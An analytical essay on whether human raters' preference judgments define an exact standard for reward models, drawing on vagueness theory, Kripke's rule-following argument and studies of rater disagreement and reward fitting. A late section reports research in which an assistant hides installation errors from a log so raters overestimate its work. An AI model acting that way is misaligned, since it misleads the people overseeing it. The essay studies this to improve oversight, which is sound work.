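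A rater's competence is harder to specify than the time they have to judge. Wright found that moral judgments fail the test because good conditions for them include a morally suitable judge, and deciding who is suitable already requires knowing something about right and wrong. The same problem arises if developers choose raters by checking their verdicts against summaries that the developers have already marked. The developers have then applied a standard before any rater has judged a summary, and the raters' job is to track it. Anyone who says that the developers' verdicts set the standard must explain what makes the developers suitable.

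Piazza (2011), in *An Epistemology for the Platonist*, worries that this conflict may be general, because any informative statement of the conditions may rely on facts that the judgments were supposed to determine. Piazza thinks some subjects can escape the conflict but arithmetic can't, and so rejects a proposal that mathematicians' best opinions constitute arithmetical truth. If Piazza is right, even a perfect mathematician only detects that 17 × 24 is 408 and doesn't make it true.

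### Summaries that nobody has judged

Raters judge only a tiny part of what a policy could write. The Reddit dataset contains tens of thousands of verdicts, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10^220 strings of 47 tokens. Most of these are gibberish, but the number of sensible summaries is still enormous. If the raters' verdicts constitute the standard, there is no standard for a summary that has no verdict, just as there is no score in scorer's discretion until the scorer gives one. Rules in a wide range of cases give definite instructions for kinds of situation that nobody has considered before, as Wright (2007) points out, but a list of past rulings does not.

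One reply is that the standard includes what the rater would say about those summaries. Wright was cautious about this move because observing a thing can change it. Suppose a red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. If "red" means "people would judge it red in good light", the chameleon is not red, because turning on the light would make it change colour. This is why Wright's statement begins with "if conditions are good" and does not cover things that nobody sees in good conditions. Summaries are easier, since reading a text does not change it.

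But hypothetical verdicts are less definite than real ones. Whether a rater would call a particular 400-word summary concise may depend on the time of day or, as Raffman's colour experiment suggests, on what the rater judged just before. Unless developers also specify these conditions, there may be no single verdict that the rater would give.

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises the problem in a much more general form. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. The person answers 125. A sceptic replies that the answer should be 5, because in the past the person used "plus" to mean a different function, "quus":

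x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as plus. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, the addition function has one value for any two numbers, whatever people think. The sceptic asks what makes it true that the person meant that function by "plus". Kripke calls the sceptic's hypothesis wild, but if it is false, some fact must make it false, and the sceptic lets the person search for that fact with perfect memory and complete knowledge of their own mind.

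The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) goes through the facts that might make someone mean plus rather than quus. A general instruction that the person learned does not settle this, because the sceptic can reinterpret its words. The person's disposition to answer 125 does not settle it either, because some numbers are too long for anyone to have any disposition to add, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. Dispositions also describe what people will say, and the question was what they ought to say. A feeling or mental image that accompanies adding does not single out one function either.

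Any finite series raises the same problem. In *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following*, Ghojogh and Ghojogh (2026) ask what comes after 2, 4, 8. Doubling gives 16, and alternately adding 2 and 4 gives 10. The formula 1165n³ − 6989n² + 12814n − 6988 also gives 2, 4 and 8, but its next term is 7004.

Suppose, likewise, that raters have judged only prose summaries. Their verdicts fit "concise" but also fit "quoncise", which applies to the same prose as "concise" and to every table, however long. Replying that the standard includes what raters would say repeats the dispositional answer, which has the same weaknesses here.

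### The argument applied to language models

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to language models, with a model's training examples in place of the person's past sums. They argue that success on a test can't by itself show that a model has acquired the rule, because even a test with unfamiliar examples adds only finitely many cases.

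Researchers trained several models on addition and then tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. Llama-3.2-1B, trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, got 94 per cent of sums right within that range, 0.1 per cent with one or two more digits, and none with three or four more. Qwen3-0.6B, trained on up to 20 digits, got 76 per cent right within its range and none beyond it. When the researchers added position markers to help it line up the digits, it got 92 per cent right within the range, 73 per cent just beyond it and 34 per cent further out. Both versions were trained on sums of the same lengths, so the difference came from the design.

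They also gave ten models 214 pairs of school word problems. The problems in each pair had the same structure but different settings and numbers. A model had to write a formula for one problem and then apply it to the other. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored 92 and 90 per cent when they solved the second problem directly, but 87 and 72 per cent when they used their formulas. With numbers from the most extreme range, these scores fell to 44 and 30 per cent.

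In another test, the researchers gave Qwen3-32B the rule itself, a procedure for adding one digit at a time. The model got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right and 39 of 100 with 35 digits. It followed the procedure correctly in only 24 of the 90 five-digit sums it got right.

The experiments are narrow, as Barman and colleagues say. The largest models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may do better. Longer numbers are also harder to read and write, apart from any difficulty in applying the addition rule. No such result could confirm or refute Kripke's sceptic, because someone who gets a 35-digit sum wrong may still mean addition by "plus", and a model that made no mistakes would still have given only finitely many answers. But the experiments do show that the gap between examples and rule has practical consequences, and that how a system generalises depends partly on something other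 than the examples. The researchers could measure this only because the longer sums have known right answers, and nobody has an equivalent answer key for "concise".

### Correction by other people

Kripke's response, on Wittgenstein's behalf, is to stop looking for a fact inside the speaker. People are entitled to say that someone means plus if that person's answers agree with theirs in enough cases, and they correct anyone who answers 5. A shared practice of using the word and correcting one another extends the rule to new cases. Barman and colleagues point out that a model taking a test faces only a fixed record of past judgments. A dataset of ratings is also a fixed record.

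This is the best reply to the objection that past verdicts don't settle how to judge new summaries. The raters belong to a much larger group of people who will go on using "concise" and arguing about it, and who can reject "quoncise" as soon as someone presents a ten-page table. But the reply doesn't support the argument for an exact standard. If correctness depends on a shared practice, a single rater can depart from it, so the rater's click does not make a summary concise. The practice also settles a case only where people would correct each other. Anyone who says that 68 + 57 is 5 gets corrected, but people may call a 400-word summary concise or deny that it is without anyone objecting. Körner called such a case a neutral candidate.

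Hart's account of scoring can combine the two readings. A scoring rule has a core of settled meaning, which the scorer must follow, and an area of open texture, where the scorer has to choose. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* notes that Hart gave judges, who are in a similar position, real discretion without reducing their work to scorer's discretion. On this view, a rater detects that a 5,000-word summary is not concise but has to choose whether a 400-word one is. This seems the most plausible description of what raters do, though it isn't clear where the settled core ends. It also has a limit, because Hart says that a game survives occasional bad rulings, but if they become frequent and the players accept them, the players are no longer playing cricket.

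Hart also noticed that a scorer's choice in a doubtful case affects one match, while a court's decision becomes a precedent. Raters are closer to courts here, because the reward model uses their choices about borderline summaries to score summaries they will never see. But courts usually publish reasons, so later judges can tell the basis for a decision. A rater's click does not show whether the 400-word summary won because of its length or its style, or because the rater was almost guessing.

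## What disagreement between raters shows

Developers can learn more about why a rater clicked by comparing several raters' verdicts. They usually report the result as an agreement rate, the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. Two raters choosing at random between two summaries would agree half the time. The raters who judged answers for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that led to ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, and the researchers in the Reddit study agreed at the same rate. Standard training methods treat the other 27 per cent as noise around a true preference. More careful raters would remove most of such noise, but people can also disagree for reasons unrelated to care.

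### Four causes and how to tell them apart

Suppose two raters compare a 250-word summary of a report with a 400-word one and choose differently. One may have made a mistake, such as not noticing that the shorter summary omits the main finding. They may have different standards, with one caring more about brevity and the other about coverage. The instructions may be unclear, so that one rater imagines a reader who knows the subject and the other imagines a newcomer. Or the case may be borderline, with neither summary clearly better even by a standard both raters share.

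If two raters disagree about whether 17 × 24 is 408, one of them has almost certainly slipped. For summaries, all four causes are possible, and each should respond differently if developers change how they collect verdicts:

| Cause | More time | Same rater judges again | Discussion | Clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Disagreement falls | Verdict may change | One rater admits a mistake | Little effect |
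| Different standards | Little effect | Verdict stays the same | Each understands the other but keeps their view | Disagreement falls only if the instructions impose one standard |
| Unclear instructions | Little effect | Verdict usually stays the same | Raters find that they were answering different questions | Disagreement falls |
| Borderline case | Little effect | Verdict may change | Raters may settle on one answer, but another two people may settle on the other | Disagreement falls only if the instructions draw a new line |

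Two raters may agree on a borderline case simply because one of them gave way. To find out whether the pair discovered anything, researchers need to compare their answer with the answers of others who discussed the same case separately. Clearer instructions can also end the disagreement, but only by changing the standard.

Disagreement can also have more than one cause at once. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement in language data, notes that when a text is ambiguous, people from different backgrounds may read it in systematically different ways. In such cases, clearer wording would remove a disagreement that looked like a difference in values.

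### Three ways to get 73 per cent

An agreement rate on its own can't show which cause is at work. Suppose that one summary in every pair really is better, and that each rater independently picks it with probability p. Two raters agree if both pick the better summary or both miss it, so the agreement rate A is

A = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p, and taking the solution above one half, gives

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

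If A is 0.73, p is about 0.84. Every pair has a right answer, and raters miss it 16 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that raters never make mistakes, but some pairs are borderline and raters decide those at random. They agree on every clear pair and on half of the borderline ones. If c is the share of clear pairs, the agreement rate is A = c + (1 − c)/2, so c = 2A − 1. An agreement rate of 73 per cent then means that 46 per cent of the pairs are clear and 54 per cent are borderline.

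Differences in raters' standards can produce the same agreement rate as errors or uncertainty. If 84 per cent of raters always prefer the fuller summary and 16 per cent always prefer the shorter one, two raters chosen at random will agree 73 per cent of the time, even though no rater ever makes a mistake or hesitates.

Real raters are presumably a mixture of these three simple cases, but the cases show what data would help. Asking four people about each pair helps to distinguish slips from coin tosses. If raters miss a right answer 16 per cent of the time on every pair, they will split two against two on about 11 per cent of pairs. If 54 per cent of pairs are coin tosses, they will split that way on about 20 per cent. A few hundred pairs would usually be enough to see the difference.

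Asking raters the same question twice helps to show whether they disagree because their standards differ. Raters with fixed tastes would repeat all their verdicts, while the careless raters and the coin-tossers would repeat only 73 per cent of theirs.

Even if raters disagree mostly on certain pairs of reports, those pairs might just be hard to judge, perhaps because the reports are long. Researchers would also have to give raters more time and any missing facts, and see whether they still disagree.

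### Why raters choose different answers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several raters compared each pair of chatbot answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The paper counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. It found that 39 per cent of the pairs diverged in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figure includes the pairs with the most disagreement, which had been left out of the published version. An agreement rate calculated from that version would have been too high.

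The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the apparent reasons into ten categories, allowing more than one reason per pair. The most common was length, which was a factor in 38 per cent of the MultiPref sample and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 sample. In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the raters had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Formatting was a factor in 20 and 32 per cent of the samples, respectively, and an unclear request in 20 and 22 per cent. For example, when a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server, one answer described the server and the other began to act like one. Errors in the answers, which raters may miss or weigh differently, were a factor in only 14 and 24 per cent.

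Raters could disagree even about arithmetic when the request was garbled. One user typed "Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals ??". One answer said that the expression was impossible to evaluate, and the other offered an interpretation. If the request is read as 3 × 9 − 7, the answer is exactly 20, but the raters were also judging whether a chatbot should guess what the user meant.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects people's individual preferences, not mistakes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues from findings like these that better training and clearer guidelines can reduce errors, but that developers can't remove variation caused by ambiguity or personal taste and should not try to.

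There is good evidence against treating all disagreement as noise, but weaker evidence for what should replace that view. The categories describe how the answers differ, not what the raters were thinking. If two raters chose the short answer about necklaces and two chose the long one, they may have had strong, opposite preferences, or all four may have been nearly indifferent. Each person judged the pair only once, so the data can't show which. The researchers also had to infer the reasons for disagreement from the texts, and they agreed with one another only moderately, scoring 0.59 and 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

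*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes the construction of a large preference dataset, reports that some preferences remained "inherently ill-defined or non-universal" even with a structured labelling procedure. When a preference is non-universal, each person may still have a definite one, so developers can decide whose preference they want, though a single reward must still combine differing raters somehow. Deciding whose preference to use doesn't help when a preference is ill-defined, because nobody has a definite one.

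### Asking the same person again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes one of the few recent tests in which raters judge the same comparisons twice. People compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, and said whether one was much better, slightly better or about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68 per cent of cases. They did so in 74 per cent of cases (34 of 46) where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59 per cent (17 of 29) where they had called it "slightly better".

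Differences between raters' standards can't explain these reversals, because each person was compared only with themselves and judged answers to their own questions. We would expect this pattern if slight preferences were often close to borderline. But with so few comparisons, a gap of 15 points could easily be chance. The count also treats a move to "about the same" as a change, and someone's needs may change in three days. More surprisingly, people failed to repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences.

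The researchers responded by training and testing their reward model only on the 291 of 821 verdicts that were "much better". This is a sensible way to get a cleaner signal, but the model learned nothing directly from the close cases.

Raters may be steadier when the question is narrower. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people score how similar two chatbot answers were on a five-point scale. It included pairs of identical answers to check for slips, and showed raters some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. It reports that individual raters were highly consistent. Different raters' scores for overall similarity were within one point of each other 78 per cent of the time, compared with the 52 per cent expected if they chose scores at random.

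Psychologists have found the same instability in much simpler judgments. In 1978 Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked people in two sessions whether various things belonged to certain categories. People consistently said that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. But they disagreed with each other about in-between items such as bookends, and often contradicted their own answers from the first session. Nobody needs more time or information to decide whether bookends are furniture, so most of these changes probably weren't slips.

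Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, explains such verdicts with a threshold model, in which people judge how similar an item is to a typical member of the category and say it belongs if it is similar enough. Hampton tested the model on McCloskey and Glucksberg's data for 482 items in 17 categories. As items became more typical, the share of people who said "yes" rose smoothly from near 0 to near 1 in an S-shaped curve, which the model fits well. The curve has no step where clear cases end and borderline cases begin, which is also how higher-order vagueness would look in data.

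A smooth curve for a group doesn't show that each person is uncertain, because people with sharp but slightly different thresholds would produce one too. The second session shows that individuals waver. This doesn't prove that there is no right answer, because if there were a hidden line between furniture and other things, as epistemicists believe, people would probably waver near it as well. Repeated judgments can therefore help separate borderline cases from fixed differences in taste, but they can't settle the philosophical dispute about what makes a case borderline.

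A rater may also have no view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when a survey repeated the same political question months later. They suspect that something similar happens when developers ask raters about unfamiliar or value-laden matters. They distinguish this from a weak preference, such as that of someone who would choose answer A in 75 per cent of contexts. A reward model could reasonably learn that preference, but a rater with no preference may still click A because it came first.

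They recommend detecting such cases by repeating questions, rewording them and changing the order of the answers. In two existing datasets, they found that inconsistent raters leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. So inconsistency doesn't simply cancel out in a large dataset. The remaining raters weren't necessarily right, since people may be more consistent because they hold stronger or simpler views.

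Consistency tests also miss raters who have understood the instructions differently. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", both will pass every test. To find these differences, developers have to ask raters what they meant or let them talk to each other.

### Researchers who talked it over

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) let raters discuss their scores on a subject that has no answer key. They wanted to measure how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research, so they first had to find out how well people do. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, wrote 135 short proposals in response to 45 prompts. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were, with four researchers assigned to each prompt.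 Each group of four then split into two pairs, which discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

Before discussion, researchers agreed with the two people in the other pair 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. By the formulas above, this rate would fit raters who find the better proposal 62 per cent of the time. It would fit equally well if raters were as likely to choose one proposal as the other in 94 per cent of the comparisons.

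The study attributes the rise in agreement to 68 per cent to discussion and a confidence filter together. Without the filter, agreement with the other pair fell from 53 per cent before discussion to 49 per cent after it. Among verdicts that researchers held with strong confidence, it rose from 59 to 68 per cent, but each figure rests on fewer than 80 comparisons. If most disagreements had been slips, discussion should have moved both pairs towards the right answers, and so towards each other. That seems to have happened only where researchers ended up very confident, if at all.

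Recordings of the discussions give some idea why. Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, summarised 129 disagreements and assigned each a main reason:

| Main reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, practicality and originality | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
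| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal should answer its prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Disagreements caused by misreading are slips, and those caused by raters weighting things differently reflect different standards. Unclear prompts are a small problem here. The largest group of disagreements is about whether a technique will work in a new setting. These fit none of the four causes, because the question has an answer but nobody in the discussion knew it. Rereading would not settle them, but running the experiment could. Disagreements caused by not knowing earlier work are similar but easier to resolve.

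The list has no entry for borderline cases. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because people who have to explain a verdict to a colleague will usually find a reason for it. In one discussion, a researcher defended a proposal as a simple and necessary first step, while the other found it unoriginal and preferred a different one. They agreed to disagree. The first researcher then gave both proposals a score of 3 but still ranked the one they had defended first.

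Agreement was higher when the two scores were further apart. Among strongly held verdicts on proposals for the same prompt, it rose from 68 to 83 per cent when the researchers kept only pairs scored at least two points apart, though this left fewer than 20 comparisons. For proposals from different prompts, which gave many more comparisons, it rose from 64 to 79 per cent. This counts against the idea that raters are equally likely to make a mistake on every pair, since a larger gap should then make no difference. It fits a standard with clear cases at the ends and doubtful ones in between, but it also fits an exact standard that is hard to apply when proposals are close.

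Baig and colleagues used these findings to choose 92 pairs of proposals for their test. A pair qualified if one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart, whether or not the other raters agreed. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. To estimate how well people would do, the team compared these answers with scores from the other pair of researchers and found 77 per cent agreement, or 83 per cent on the 50 test pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

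This is a good way to build a test, but a score on it measures performance on comparisons that at least one expert found easy. Even on those, experts disagreed about a fifth of the time. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the team also posted *TASTE*, objected that reading and discussion took only about ten minutes per proposal, too little for a considered opinion. That seems right, so some of the remaining disagreement might disappear with more time. The study did not vary the time, so it doesn't show how much.

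When the benchmark appeared in August 2026, the best AI model, Fable 5, matched the chosen answers 60 per cent of the time. Most other models were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, so the margin of error on each score is about ten points either way, and small differences between models mean little.

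Some of the models' disagreement with the researchers looks like a difference in standards. Fable 5's preferences had a correlation of 0.75 with its own importance ratings. The researchers' choices had a correlation of only 0.23 with those same ratings, and 0.36 with originality. Hiding the original prompt also raised the models' scores by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same prompt, because the models had given too much weight to how well a proposal answered it. The researchers had been instructed not to focus on that, and the models saw the same instructions, so clearer wording might not have been enough to make the models apply the researchers' standard.

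## What a reward fitted to ratings specifies

A reward model trained on raters' choices gives every summary a definite score, even in borderline cases where a rater's choice may be little better than a guess. It might score a 400-word summary 1.7 and a 410-word one 1.6. The scores measure how often raters choose one output over another, not the standard the raters apply. That share can be exact even if the standard is inexact and many of the choices were guesses.

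### What the number measures

Suppose that 80 per cent of raters prefer summary A to summary B, and that a developer has collected a very large number of their verdicts on this pair. If q is the probability that the comparison formula gives to "A preferred", the average penalty per verdict, which fitting makes as small as possible, is

−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The penalty is 0.69 if q is 0.5, 0.50 if q is 0.8, and 0.64 if q is 0.95. It is lowest when q equals the actual share of raters, 0.8. The formula gives that probability when

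r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

A gap of 1.39 points between A and B means that raters choose A four times as often as B. The gap is the same whether each rater picks A 80% of the time or 80% of raters always pick A and the rest always pick B.

The reward is therefore exact about predicted approval, but not necessarily about the standard. If 80 per cent of hurried raters preferred 398 to 408 as the product of 17 and 24, the fit would put 398 ahead by the same 1.39 points. This would correctly describe those raters' preferences, even though the product is 408.

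The fitted scores also have no pass mark, which an exact standard needs to separate outputs that meet it from those that fail. Liu and colleagues note that verdicts fix only the differences between scores. Since raters compare outputs for the same prompt, each prompt has its own arbitrary zero. Five excellent summaries of one report and five rambling summaries of another could therefore receive the same five scores, if raters split in the same proportions over each set. A developer can add a pass mark, for example by accepting any summary that scores above the average human-written one, but it would not come from the ratings.

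### Three summaries and two kinds of rater

With two outputs, the fit reproduces the raters' split exactly. With three or more, there may be no set of scores that reproduces every split. Suppose summaries A, B and C of a report have 100, 300 and 600 words. Fifty-five per cent of the raters think shorter is better and rank them A, B, C. The other 45 per cent find A too thin and rank them B, C, A.

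If the developer has raters compare all three pairs equally often and allows each summary its own score, the fit puts B about 0.53 above A, and A about 0.99 above C:

| Comparison | Actual share of raters | Share predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| B preferred to A | 45% | 63% |
| A preferred to C | 55% | 73% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

The fit predicts that most raters prefer B to A, although most prefer A to B. More data would not correct this. The formula can match the 55 per cent who prefer A to each of the others only if B and C have equal scores, but it would then predict an even split between B and C, when everyone prefers B. The fit has to compromise, and it does so in such a way that, for each summary, the average predicted share of wins equals the average actual share. A wins 55 per cent of its comparisons with each rival, and its predicted shares, 37 per cent against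 B and 73 per cent against C, also average 55. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whose work came before Bradley and Terry's.

The order of the scores therefore depends on average wins, as in the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point from each voter for every rival the voter ranks lower. With 100 raters, A gets 55 × 2 = 110 points, B gets 55 + 45 × 2 = 145, and C gets 45. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that if raters compare all pairs equally often, the fit always ranks outputs by their Borda count. This is because if B won more often than A on average but did not have a higher score, the formula would predict that B does no better than A against any rival. If A's predicted average then matched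 its actual one, B's would be too low.

If the developer leaves out C, only the comparison between A and B remains. Since 55 per cent of raters prefer A, the fit puts A ahead by 0.20. No rater has changed their mind, but the order of A and B has reversed because the developer removed a summary that everyone thought worse than B.

Adding outputs can have the same effect. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that adding an exact copy of one of three options can change which option comes first. In the example, if the comparisons included nine almost identical versions of A, and raters chose between those at random, A would return to the top. This is a realistic worry with language models, which often produce many paraphrases of the same answer. The number of paraphrases of A in the data has nothing to do with how good A is.

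Many developers reduce several raters' verdicts on a pair to the majority's choice before fitting, which changes the result again. Halpern and colleagues explain that the scores then follow the number of majority contests each output wins. A wins both of its contests, so it comes first even with C included. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the failure to pick an output that wins all its contests as a known defect of Borda-like fits. But 45 per cent of raters rank A last, while everyone ranks B first or second, so a developer who wants to avoid annoying users might reasonably prefer B. Either choice is consistent with the verdicts, so the ranking depends on the developer's procedure.

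Raters could also change the outcome by misreporting their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that they can have an incentive to do so. If the 55 per cent who like short summaries pretended to prefer C to B, the count would be 110 for A, 100 for C and 90 for B, and A would win. A rater who did this would be trying to control the reward, and their verdicts would no longer reflect any standard.

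The fit also ignores how much raters care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If those customers make up 80 per cent of raters, answers without the information score 1.39 points higher, however much the information matters to the other 20 per cent. They prove that no method can always correctly rank outputs by average benefit from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. They add that giving more weight to strong feelings could let a small group with extreme preferences dominate. Collecting two comparisons from each rater instead of one might help. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which this is enough to work out the mixture of rater types, under certain assumptions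 about how preferences are structured.

### How closely real reward models match raters

These results assume unlimited verdicts and a separate score for each output. A real reward model has to score outputs that nobody has rated, so it uses one set of parameters for all outputs, and changing one output's score changes others. Halpern and colleagues discuss a theorem about simple models that score an output by adding up weighted features. It shows that the best-fitting weights can score B above A even when every rater prefers A, because the same weights have to fit all the comparisons at once. The theorem does not show how often this happens.

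There is better evidence about pairs on which raters split. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on their two datasets and found that the models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even when training included every rater's verdict. Training on all the verdicts helped a little. On MultiPref pairs that most raters called a tie, a model trained on majority choices gave its preferred answer a 66 per cent chance on average, and one trained on all verdicts gave it 58 per cent. A larger published model gave 76 per cent on the same ties, not far below the 84 per cent it gave when raters agreed. The scores of a typical reward model from 2024, when these were made, were therefore a poor guide to whether raters had been undecided, though newer models may do better.

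Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, call a reward model calibrated on pairs if its predicted probabilities match how often raters choose each output. For example, across all the comparisons where the model gives one output an 80 per cent chance of being preferred, raters should choose that output 80 per cent of the time. They tested reward models on a benchmark that requires picking the best of four answers. Better-calibrated models tended to pick more accurately, but the link was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precise constraints. One explanation they offer is that a small slip makes a mathematical answer completely wrong, so a model's confidence follows correctness less closely. Because the benchmark designates a best answer to each question, the results give little evidence about whether the models would predict a split among raters.

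### Raters who see only part of the work

So far the raters have seen everything they were judging. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) covers cases where they don't. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the log shows no error, the rater can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install a package or tried, failed and hid the failure.

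When raters see everything and choose according to the comparison formula, unlimited verdicts determine the value they place on every course of action, up to a constant. Raters who see only a log judge what they believe happened. The usual fitting procedure treats their verdicts as judgments of what really happened, so it learns how good each course of action looks. In the illustration, a successful step is worth 1 point and a failed one is worth −5. A success followed by a visible failure scores −4, but if the failure is hidden and the rater trusts the clean log, the same sequence scores 1.

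Lang and colleagues prove that if training on a reward fitted to ratings favours a policy that is not the best by the raters' own values, then, compared with the best policy, it must make raters overestimate its work more, sacrifice real value to stop them underestimating it, or both. For example, an assistant does the second when it fills the log with detail the user does not want, to show that it did the job.

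Modelling what raters believe may not be enough to recover their values. Lang and colleagues show that verdicts can fail to determine those values even when a developer knows exactly what each rater would think had happened on seeing each log. A log that reports a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. If raters think the two equally likely, a developer can learn only the average of the two values from their verdicts. An average of 4 fits values of 4 and 4, 3 and 5, or 100 and −92. If the 100 belonged to the installation with error messages switched off, an assistant trained on those values would switch them off whenever it could. Collecting more verdicts on the same logs would not help, because raters with any of these values would give identical verdicts.

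This ambiguity does not always arise. In another of their examples, assuming that a session's value is the sum of its steps' values rules out all but one solution, apart from the constant. The researchers also ran small experiments with simulated raters in four settings. Ordinary fitting never led to the best behaviour. Fitting that allowed for the raters' beliefs did so in three settings, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. The experiments are only a proof of concept, because they assumed that the developer knew the raters' beliefs perfectly.

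*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) makes the idea more realistic by assuming that raters think about a few features of what happened, such as whether a robot grasped the ball. If developers know that the rater believed the robot had grasped it, they can credit the rater's approval to grasping rather than to placing a hand in front of the camera. The ambiguity disappears if raters' beliefs across everything they see are varied enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur. Lang and Forré do not expect anyone to describe real raters' beliefs exactly. They suggest using large AI models to approximate them, but have not tested this.

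The same problem affects summaries. A rater who has not read the report will give similar verdicts on two fluent summaries, one faithful and one with an invented finding. Those verdicts provide some information about such summaries on average, but they don't show how much worse the invented finding makes one of them. Lang and colleagues assume that the rater has a definite value for every course of action, but the rater may have none for a borderline summary.

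### What the number could stand for

Whether "concise" has an exact cutoff depends partly on which theory of vagueness is right. Suppose the epistemicists are right and there is a hidden line at 437 words. A reward fitted to comparisons between summaries can't estimate that line, because comparisons rank summaries without setting a cutoff. The developer could instead ask raters to label single summaries "concise" or "long-winded" and take the length at which they split evenly. But that length would match the hidden line only if raters were as likely to err in one direction as in the other. Nobody could check this without already knowing where the line is, and on Williamson's account nobody can know that.

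For a supervaluationist, a reward with a pass mark is one precisification among many, and it only has to respect the clear cases. In the example of the three summaries, the fitted order B, A, C matches no rater's order, but it is still acceptable because it agrees with every rater that B is better than C. However, the fit also represents "B is better than A" as a gap between two scores, even though acceptable orders disagree about it. The theorem about weighted features raises a more serious problem, because a reward that reverses a unanimous preference gets a clear case wrong and so is not an acceptable precisification.

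A set of rewards would suit this theory better than a single one. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward functions together, so that the share of functions preferring one output to another matches the share of raters who do. Two functions are enough to reproduce every split over the three summaries exactly. One ranks them A, B, C and has a weight of 55 per cent, and the other ranks them B, C, A and has a weight of 45 per cent. Both put B above C, but they disagree about A and B, which distinguishes the clear case from the unclear one. But the weights are an addition to the theory, because for a supervaluationist a claim that holds on 95 per cent of precisifications is no more true than one that holds on 55 per cent. Training on each reward function would also produce a different policy, so someone would still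 have to decide which summary a user gets.

The degree theory already uses numbers, but the fitted reward doesn't always match the degrees it might assign. If the degree to which something is a table is the share of people who would call it one, as Shepherdson suggested, then the degree to which A is better than B might be the share of raters who prefer A. With two outputs, the fit recovers this share. With three summaries, the degree to which B is better than A should be 0.45, but the fit gives 0.63. The average share of wins doesn't work as a degree of quality either. B's average is 0.725 when C is included and 0.45 when it isn't, although whether a 300-word summary is good surely doesn't depend on whether somebody also wrote a 600-word one.

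It is safer to treat the reward as a prediction of how particular raters would choose within a particular set of comparisons than to adopt any of the three readings, none of which fits well. Treating it this way doesn't require a theory of vagueness.

### Whether mathematics can settle a vague standard

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that mathematical formalism alone cannot resolve vagueness about whether an AI system is safe. They call a norm uncertain if it exists but the system has not learned it yet, and indeterminate if there is no prior standard or consensus to learn. Learning a reward from people's choices treats norms as uncertain. If the norms are indeterminate, more data will not supply a standard, and the developers have to settle one with the people the system will affect, including those who object to the system.

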